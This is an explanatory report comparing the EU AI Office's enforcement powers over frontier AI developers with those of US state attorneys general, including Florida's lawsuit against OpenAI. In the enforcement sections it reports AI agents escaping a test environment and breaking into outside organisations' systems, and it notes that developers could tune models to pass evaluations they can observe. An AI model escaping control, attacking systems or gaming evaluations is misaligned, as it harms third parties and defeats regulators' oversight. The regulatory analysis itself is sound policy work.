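# Penalties and enforcement capacity: the EU AI Office compared with US state attorneys general

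## The laws being compared and the bodies that enforce them

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that places safety and transparency duties on developers of the most capable AI models and sets financial penalties for violations. The laws are the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (usually called by its bill number, SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). The duties overlap a good deal, but the enforcers have much less in common. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises developers through its AI Office and fines them by its own decision. In California and New York, the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, must sue the developer and persuade a court to order payment.

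### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act applies directly in every EU member state and covers much more than large models. It bans some uses of AI and regulates "high-risk" systems, for instance in employment or medical devices. The counterpart to the American laws is its Chapter V, on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text with the most recent changes marked. Article 53 sets four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning any company that develops one and places it on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The provider must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to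 understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

The Act imposes heavier obligations on providers of the most capable models, which it classifies as posing "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps, the usual measure of the computing used to train a model). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may also classify a model on its own initiative. Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, including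 through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

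These are broad standards. Article 55 sets no deadline in days for incident reports and no measure of adequate cybersecurity. Much of the detail is in a code of practice, which providers may rely on to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed it. Those that have not must show another adequate way of meeting the duties.

The Act is also unclear about models that a company has not released. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks, including those that arise from a model's development. The American statutes expressly address internal use.

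### Duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The two state laws share most of their wording, because New York rewrote its act in March 2026 to follow California's. Both apply to "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. They place their main obligations on a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Both address "catastrophic risk", which SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,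 by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

The central duty is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. In this document, the company explains, under ten headings, how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does when one has, and how it uses outside assessors, secures the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and manages risks from using its own models internally. Both legislatures made the company's own commitments binding, so a large developer breaks the law if it departs from its framework, but neither prescribed where the danger thresholds should lie or which safeguards a company must adopt. The developer may rewrite the framework, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. A developer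 that commits to little in its framework therefore has fewer ways to violate this duty.

Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially changed model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The system cards that companies already publish with new models count if they contain the required information. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months.

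Both laws prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their management of it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

The two states differ most visibly in incident reporting. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident", a narrow category that in most of its forms requires actual harm. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final RAISE Act, allows 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that such an incident has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

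Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California's SB 53, unlike New York's RAISE Act, protects whistleblowers. Of the two laws, only the RAISE Act requires each large developer to file a statement disclosing its ownership and contact points and to pay a share of the cost of running the scheme.

Under both acts, frontier developers of any size must report incidents and publish the basic transparency report, but an attorney general can seek penalties only from large ones.

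### An administrative supervisor and two litigators

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce Chapter V, so national regulators cannot fine a company for breaching it. The Commission must entrust the work to the AI Office. The Act defines the office as a "function" of the Commission, so it is not a separate agency, and any reference to it counts legally as a reference to the Commission. In practice, AI Office staff monitor providers and gather evidence, and the Commission adopts the fine. Outsiders can also prompt a case. The European Commission explains that companies that build AI systems on someone else's model may lodge a complaint when they think the model's provider has broken its duties.

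Lawyers call this administrative fining, because the authority that investigates also decides. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It may ask to see the file, though only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the confidential parts. The Commission then either closes the case or finds that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and sets the fine. It must do this within five years of the conduct, but each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a normal maximum of ten years in total. No judge takes part unless the company challenges the fine, in which case the Court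 of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase it.

An attorney general cannot impose a penalty directly. SB 53 allows the state to recover a penalty only through a civil action brought by the attorney general, and the RAISE Act also has the attorney general sue. Before filing, the attorney general can demand documents or testimony with an investigative subpoena, which a court can enforce. After filing, the state has to prove the violation and argue for a sum, which both statutes tie to the violation's severity. Section 1427 of the RAISE Act allows the New York attorney general only to "bring a civil action" to recover penalties, so the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) uses shorthand when it describes the attorney general as "imposing" them.

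The Commission can fine a company without going to court, and the company owes the fine unless it persuades a court to set the fine aside. A state attorney general must win a judgment or reach a settlement before the company owes a penalty.

However, a state attorney general enforces many of the state's laws, while the AI Office works within the AI Act. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave duties under other laws in place, so an attorney general need not rely on either one to sue an AI company over its conduct.

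### The state agencies behind the attorneys general

In both states, incident reports go to a different body from the one that sues. In California they go to the Office of Emergency Services, which Morrison Foerster (2025) describe as the state's public safety and emergency management agency. The office runs the reporting channel, must review the reports, and receives developers' confidential summaries on internal use. From 1 January 2027 it must also publish an anonymised report each year. SB 53 gives it no power to fine or inspect developers. It may pass incident reports to other state agencies but need not. The act gives the attorney general one direct source of information, employees who work on critical safety risks, and protects them from retaliation for reporting dangers or violations.

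New York created a new office inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office collects the same kinds of report as its Californian counterpart and must at least consider forwarding them to the attorney general. Unlike California's agency, it can also write rules, including additional reporting requirements, and recover its costs from the large developers. It can also, after notice and a hearing, fine a developer $1,000 for each day that the developer fails to file its disclosure statement or leaves false information in it uncorrected. Penalties for failing to report an incident or to follow a safety framework still require a lawsuit by the attorney general.

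### Dates and ceilings

The EU's duties on model providers took effect a year before the AI Office could enforce them. Providers that placed a model on the market on or after 2 August 2025 had to comply from the start, but at first the AI Office could only receive information and hold what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The procedural rules for fines took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

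The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but kept the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 101*, an official copy of the fining rule that includes the amendments, gives the ceiling as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that, as a result of the amendments, the AI Office now also supervises certain AI systems that model providers offer themselves, along with AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

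Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. The legislative history in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), an online copy of the penalty clause, lists no amendments after the original 2025 enactment.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendment, which lowered the penalties among other changes, on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 nobody can seek penalties under it.

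| Law | Maximum penalty | Who sets the amount | Available from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (general-purpose models) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Court, in a suit by the attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, main duties | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Court, in a suit by the attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
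| RAISE Act, disclosure statement | $1,000 per day, plus any unpaid share of costs | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

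## The view that the EU is the stronger enforcer

The case for the EU as the stronger enforcer rests mainly on what the Commission can do before it imposes a fine, and less on the fine's size. The Commission can demand a company's safety documents, test its model and tell it to take the model off the EU market. It can do all of this without a judge's permission, and the maximum fine for refusing is the same as for breaking the Act's main duties.

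Supporters of the European approach differ over how the Commission should use its powers. Commission officials mostly describe the powers as a support for cooperation. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes one official who promised a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Safety advocates and some members of the European Parliament want firmer enforcement. In July 2026 an open letter urged Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". It argued that the regime will be credible only if the Commission imposes penalties where they are due. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several members of the Parliament, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University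 of Pavia whose director also signed.

Both camps see an advantage in having a single enforcer. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) contrasts the rules on general-purpose models with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which is enforced by national authorities that must coordinate on cross-border cases. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that splitting the work among 27 countries slowed GDPR enforcement, partly because some authorities had too few resources. A model provider answers only to the Commission, so it cannot benefit from a lenient or overstretched national regulator.

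### Requesting documents and information

The AI Office would normally begin a case by talking with the provider. It may invite the provider to a "structured dialogue" before using any of its investigative powers, and it held less formal technical talks with companies throughout the year before August 2026. The AI Office calls those talks "a first tool of choice" in the European Commission's official FAQ answer, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It expects to continue and perhaps intensify them, and to use its formal powers when talking is not enough.

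The mildest formal power is the request for information. Under Article 91, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may ask for the documentation that a provider must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any further information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company may reply through its lawyers but remains fully responsible for what they send.

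The Commission's scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also prompt a request for information it needs for its own work. Until August 2026 a provider could decline to answer without risking a fine. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would then "become mandatory", according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August.

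McNeil (2026) adds in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission reserves the right to interview a company's staff. However, Articles 91 to 93 cover documents, information and access to models, and give the Commission no express power to compel an interview.

### Evaluating the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate how a model behaves rather than relying only on what the company has written about it (European Commission, *Article 92*). It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can evaluate a model only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks from one of the most capable models. The scientific panel can prompt an investigation of systemic risks with a "qualified alert".

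The Act mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside software send queries to a model, and through other technical means, including source code. The procedural regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026 is much more detailed, listing the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while an evaluator interacts with it. Evaluators may receive every level of access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission sets the deadline and can specify the speed and capacity required, and the company may not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

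These details matter because customers usually use a version of the model with safeguards around it, and an evaluator who can reach only that version may learn much about the safeguards but little about the model's underlying abilities. The Commission can also require the company to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise the company could see which tests they ran and adjust the model to pass them.

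The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose them from the scientific panel or through an open call, and it may keep a standing list. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether the expert and a provider share ownership, management or staff, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object in writing to an expert's independence or qualifications but cannot veto the appointment.

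The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, welcomed these rules when they were still a draft. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* described the provisions it discussed as "meaningful clarifications" that would help the EU scrutinise models and hold their providers accountable.

### Requiring changes or removing a model from the market

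The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure that the Commission can request if it is dissatisfied with what it finds. The Commission can tell a provider to comply with Article 53, which contains the documentation and copyright duties, or with Article 54, which requires companies outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. It can tell a provider to mitigate a risk, but only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. It can also tell a provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article's only condition for this most drastic measure is the general one that it be "necessary and appropriate".

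The Commission cannot simply order a company to comply with Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. To change a company's conduct on those duties, it has to evaluate the model and then require mitigation, restrict the model, or threaten a fine for the breach itself.

A company that ignores the Commission's request can be fined, even though the article's word "request" sounds voluntary. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, a copy of the passage in the Act's preamble that explains the penalties, confirms that lawmakers intended this. However, the Commission cannot cut off European customers itself. It depends on the company to do so, and if the company refuses, the remedy in Articles 93 and 101 is a fine.

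Companies can also settle. During a structured dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk may offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make them legally binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law. If a company later breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the case.

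The procedural regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The measures may include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one.

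### The fine

Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, "whichever is higher". The fixed sum is therefore the ceiling for any company with turnover below €500 million, and the percentage is the ceiling for larger ones. The article sets no minimum. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently when it did one of four things:

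- infringed the provisions of the Act that apply to it;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all four grounds. It has no lower maximum for obstruction, although Christoph gives one of 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million. It also does not require proof that anyone suffered harm.

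The Commission sets the amount of a fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and must consider proportionality and appropriateness. It must also take into account any commitments the company made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. The fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". These criteria leave the Commission much discretion, and no decisions under the Act yet show how it will use it.

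The company has a right to be heard before the Commission adopts a fine. Besides the written reply and access to the file described earlier, it is entitled to every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with confidential passages removed. It may ask for more time, but the Commission need not consider anything that arrives after the deadline. The Commission may reopen a closed case if, for example, the company supplied misleading information or the risks from the model have changed significantly.

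Article 101 gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, which means it can change them. In most disputes over an EU decision, judges ask only whether the decision was lawful. A company can also challenge the Commission's other decisions under the Act, such as a demand for access or an order to withdraw a model. While a challenge to a fine is pending, the limitation period for imposing it stops running. Once the fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and that period restarts whenever the Commission acts to enforce payment.

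### How complaints and tips reach the AI Office

The AI Office opened three reporting channels around the time its powers took effect. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is for people with a professional connection to a model provider or to a company whose AI systems the office supervises. They can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents, and remain anonymous while answering follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Being able to ask those questions makes an anonymous report much more useful to investigators, particularly when the evidence is technical.

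EU law also protects whistleblowers against retaliation, but it covers reports of AI Act breaches only if they are made on or after 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. An employee who reported a breach before then may have to rely on protections in other fields, such as product safety or data protection.

Companies that build products on another company's model have a separate complaints channel. Their complaints may concern any breach of Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These companies work with the model every day and may notice missing or inaccurate documentation before the regulator does. If such a complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant's views before it closes the case.

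The general public can also file complaints through the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, giving their identity, the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description of the alleged breach. The tool is of limited use against a company in its role as a model developer. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes it as a way to report providers of the AI *systems* that the office supervises, such as a chatbot offered by the company that made the underlying model.

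### Why obstruction and recall may matter more than the percentage

Most of the evidence about a frontier model is inside the company that made it. Christoph treats the power to request information as the foundation of the scheme, because without reliable information the AI Office cannot tell whether a provider meets its duties. After an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained in July 2026 that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, which quotes Benifei, also reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

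Having the same maximum fine for obstruction and substantive breaches is valuable. If the maximum for refusing to cooperate were much lower, a company with something serious to hide might do better to refuse and pay. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, stresses that the Commission can fine a company for refusing an information request without proving any other violation. Such a case should also be easier to prove, because the Commission has to show that a deadline passed or an answer was misleading, rather than win a technical argument about whether the company's cybersecurity was "adequate". It must also show that the company was at least negligent.

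This argument is limited because violations with the same maximum fine won't necessarily receive equal fines. The Commission has to weigh the gravity and duration of a violation, so it would presumably fine a company far less for a late answer than for a long failure to control a dangerous model.

Another reason the power to restrict or recall a model appeals to safety advocates is that the Commission can use it, under Article 93, before anyone is hurt, whereas a fine punishes something that has already happened. Risto Uuk, head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, told The Next Web that companies should act to prevent harm and not only to correct it afterwards. An order to leave the market would pressure them to do so. It would also cost a company its European sales while it lasted, whereas a fine has a maximum that a rich developer can calculate in advance and treat as an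 expense. Even if the Commission never issues such an order, the possibility gives a provider a reason to offer serious commitments during a dialogue.

The threat's credibility depends on how much removal would hurt Europe. The Next Web points out that the EU has no industry-leading alternative to the American and Chinese models, so the Commission would be taking a tool away from European businesses that may have built products on it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the Parliament who monitors the law's rollout, welcomed the new powers but said that Europe still lacked the capital to finance its own alternatives. Removal also works poorly against open-weight models, because users who have downloaded the weights can keep running them. An order covering the EU market would not stop a company from using the model in its own laboratories or selling it in the United States.

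### The objection that the powers are untried and slow

Critics can point out that by early December 2026 there had been no public announcement of a fine or a recall under the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The procedure also has many steps. The AI Office prefers to start with dialogue. It can test a model for compliance only after finding the company's information insufficient, and it can require mitigation of a systemic risk only after testing the model. A fine then requires preliminary findings and a hearing, and may involve years of litigation. The Commission's procedural regulation lets it impose a fine as late as ten years after the conduct if it keeps the investigation active. AI companies release new models every few months, so a fine may well concern a model that nobody uses any more.

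Article 101 also has a gap that would matter most when the Commission needs a company to comply quickly. It refers to "periodic penalty payments", which build up for as long as a company refuses to comply, but its first paragraph empowers the Commission to impose only fines.

Supporters reply that a regulator can change behaviour long before it fines anyone. Christoph cites as a precedent the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, whose main duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023. Within months the Commission had opened proceedings against X, and it later opened others against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases produced a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms which might have treated the law as a formality took it more seriously once the Commission began requesting information and publishing preliminary findings. Binding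 commitments could also bring results without years of litigation. The AI Office is new to enforcement, but the Commission has experience with it, and in July 2026 announced a fine of €890 million against Google under the Digital Markets Act, another EU digital law.

The precedent supports part of this reply by showing that the Commission is willing to open cases early against large companies, but Christoph does not measure how much the platforms changed. Christoph also notes that the team behind the Digital Services Act had a larger staff and years of experience in competition cases, while the AI Office has a small staff.

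Interim measures are the best answer to the complaint about speed, because the Commission can order them before it opens proceedings. Their legal basis may be weak, however. The power to order them is in the procedural regulation, not in Articles 91 to 93 or 101, and the Act authorises that regulation to lay down only "detailed arrangements" and safeguards for evaluations and fines. A company kept off the market by an interim order could argue that the regulation exceeds what the Act allows. The four grounds for a fine do not mention interim orders, so the Commission might have to rely on Article 93 or the underlying infringement to punish a company that defied one. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on these questions.

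A more basic doubt is whether the Act covers the kind of incident that most worries its supporters. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the law covers models that escape from a test environment. If the law does not cover them, the power to demand access or order a recall will be of little help in such a case, however quickly the Commission acts.

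Many advocates accept that unused powers will not deter anyone for long. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the open letter, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". That period ends in early February 2027. Touzet wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks, and not to wait for a major incident.

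## The view that state attorneys general are the stronger enforcers

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are only a small part of the laws a state attorney general can use against an AI company. An attorney general also enforces the state's general laws against fraud, dangerous products and public hazards, which apply to an AI developer as much as to a carmaker or a drug company. If a developer misleads its customers without breaching the AI Act, the AI Office has to leave the matter to another authority, but an attorney general can sue.

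The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* treats state lawsuits against AI companies as the American counterpart to European legislation. Attorneys general bring cases under consumer protection and product liability law, and the courts decide what AI companies owe their users. If that is right, the penalty ceilings in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are a poor guide to what a state can do to a developer.

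California's general powers matter most, because OpenAI, Anthropic and several other leading developers have their headquarters there. Florida was the first state to use similar powers against OpenAI.

### Investigative subpoenas

An attorney general can collect evidence before filing a lawsuit. California's Government Code, from section 11180 onward, lets the attorney general demand documents and electronic records, send written questions and summon witnesses to testify under oath. The office does not have to show that a company probably broke the law. If the company objects, a court considers whether the attorney general has authority to investigate the subject, whether the demand is specific enough and whether the information is reasonably relevant. New York and Florida give their attorneys general similar powers.

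A subpoena is similar to the AI Office's request for information, but it can go to anyone who has relevant evidence, including former employees, contractors and investors. Requests under Article 91 of the AI Act can go only to the model's provider. A subpoena can also compel a person to testify, which the AI Act does not expressly allow the Commission to do.

Attorneys general have less power than the Commission when a company refuses to hand over information. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a formal request, but an attorney general must first ask a judge to order the company to comply. The company risks punishment for contempt of court only if it defies that order. In November 2019, Xavier Becerra, then California's attorney general, had to ask a San Francisco court to make Facebook answer subpoenas in a privacy investigation that had begun the year before.

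### The Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". The state needs to prove only one of the three. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money. "Unfair" can cover conduct that no specific statute forbids, although California courts have disagreed about the test for unfairness.

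Under the "unlawful" branch, the state can treat a business's breach of almost any other federal, state or local law in the course of trade as a violation of the Unfair Competition Law too. If a large frontier developer departed from its published safety framework, the attorney general could seek a penalty under SB 53 and also plead the same breach as an unlawful business practice. The second claim would let the attorney general seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. SB 53's penalty clause does not mention injunctions.

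Borrowing might even reach smaller frontier developers, which have some duties under SB 53 but do not face its penalties. These developers would argue that the legislature exempted them deliberately and that the attorney general should not use another statute to undo that choice. The courts have not settled the question.

The maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation. That is far less than the $1 million in SB 53, but a practice that affects millions of customers may involve many violations, depending on how the court counts them. In setting the amount, the judge considers how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and the company's assets and net worth. The state generally has four years to sue, and these penalties are normally added to those under other laws. New York's attorney general has a similar tool in section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, which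 covers repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business.

### Public nuisance and injunctions

Public nuisance is a much older legal claim. It covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with health, safety or other rights the public shares, and governments traditionally used it against things like polluting factories and blocked roads. The state can ask for "abatement", a court order requiring whoever is responsible to remove the hazard or pay for its removal.

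In the California lead paint litigation, counties and cities sued companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, and the courts held three of them responsible for the cost of finding and removing the hazard. The law sets no fixed maximum for such an order, because the cost depends on the size of the problem. Abatement is harder to define for an AI model. A court might require better safeguards or a fund for people the model had harmed, but courts have no established method for deciding when a model has stopped being a nuisance.

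Injunctions are probably more useful against a developer, because a court can issue one at several stages of a case. A temporary restraining order lasts days or weeks, a preliminary injunction usually lasts until trial, and a permanent one follows a judgment. California's Supreme Court made preliminary injunctions easier for governments to obtain in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983). Where a statute authorises an injunction and the government shows it will probably win, the judge presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can try to rebut this presumption.

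An injunction is also harder to ignore than a measure under the AI Act. If a company refuses to take a model off the European market, the Commission's remedy is a fine. A judge can hold a company in contempt for disobeying an injunction, and in a serious case can jail the individuals responsible.

### Discovery and testimony under oath

Once the state has sued, each side can obtain evidence from the other through a process called discovery. The state can demand internal emails and test results, require written answers under oath and question executives in recorded interviews called depositions. A witness who knowingly lies about something material commits perjury. A company that hides evidence may face sanctions, which in extreme cases include losing the case by default.

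Discovery can uncover evidence that no regulator would have known to ask for. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes a 2017 note that executives "cannot say we are committed to the non-profit". The quotation comes from press coverage of the diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, which had become evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Florida used it to argue that OpenAI had planned to pursue profit while presenting itself as a charity.

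Discovery also has drawbacks for the state. The company can demand documents from the attorney general and question the state's experts, and judges often keep commercially sensitive material confidential.

### Joint action by several states

Attorneys general often investigate a company together. A few states lead the work and the others contribute staff, money or evidence. They may then file one lawsuit, file separately in their own courts, or negotiate a settlement that all of them sign. In 1998, 46 states signed a joint settlement with the largest tobacco companies. In October 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over its products' effects on children.

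State attorneys general have already acted together to put pressure on AI companies. In August 2025, 44 of them sent leading AI companies a joint letter warning that they would hold the companies accountable for harm to children. The letter imposed no obligations, but it showed the companies that many offices were watching the same problem.

The EU relies on a single enforcer, so a model provider faces no fine under Chapter V if the Commission decides not to pursue one. If California's attorney general decides not to sue, New York's or Florida's still can, under their own laws. A developer therefore has to worry about the most aggressive attorney general in the country. Joint cases lose some of this advantage because the participating states have to agree on strategy and settlement terms.

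### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in the circuit court for Highlands County. Florida had no equivalent of SB 53 to rely on, and the complaint shows how much a state can build from general law alone. It has ten counts:

| Type of claim | Counts | What Florida alleges |
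|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | 4 | OpenAI misled users about ChatGPT's safety and reliability, treated them unfairly and collected children's data without parental consent |
| Negligence and gross negligence | 2 | OpenAI failed to test ChatGPT adequately or warn of its risks, and ignored its own scientists' concerns |
| Product liability | 2 | ChatGPT has a defective design and lacks adequate warnings |
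| Fraudulent misrepresentation | 1 | OpenAI said that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers when it knew or should have known otherwise |
| Public nuisance | 1 | ChatGPT endangers health and safety across the state |

Florida's claim about children's data relies on a violation of another law, as claims under California's "unlawful" branch do. Federal law requires online services to obtain a parent's consent before collecting personal information from anyone they know is under 13. Florida sued under its own Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act rather than the federal law, arguing that a breach of the federal rules is also an unfair practice under the state act.

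The state act allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation counts as wilful if the defendant should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida also asked for damages, including punitive damages, and for money to abate the alleged nuisance. It wants permanent injunctions to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting young children's data without notice and consent.

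Florida named Altman in every count except fraudulent misrepresentation. A chief executive is not automatically liable for what a company does, so the state alleges that Altman took part personally by choosing which features went into ChatGPT and pushing out the GPT-4o model without enough safety review. If the state proves this, Altman could owe money alongside the company. The AI Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the provider, so the Commission cannot make an executive personally liable in this way.

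Florida's suit put pressure on OpenAI before any judge had considered its merits. The Next Web noted that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and would have to disclose the case to investors. State prosecutors also opened a criminal investigation, which the AI Office has no power to do. They opened it after reading the ChatGPT conversations of a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

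The parties spent the first months of the case disputing which court should hear it. By mid-July it was in federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon, as Breckenridge reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida had tried to avoid this by stating in its complaint that it was making no federal claims. It called OpenAI's arguments for federal court "frivolous" and an attempt at delay, according to Mealey's in *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). Florida won, and Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026) reported the case's return in mid-September.

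On 28 September Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction that went well beyond the original complaint. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT. The state also objects to the chatbot's use of first-person language and its tendency to prolong conversations. As evidence that OpenAI cannot control its technology, Florida cited incidents in which the company's agents broke into or attacked outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

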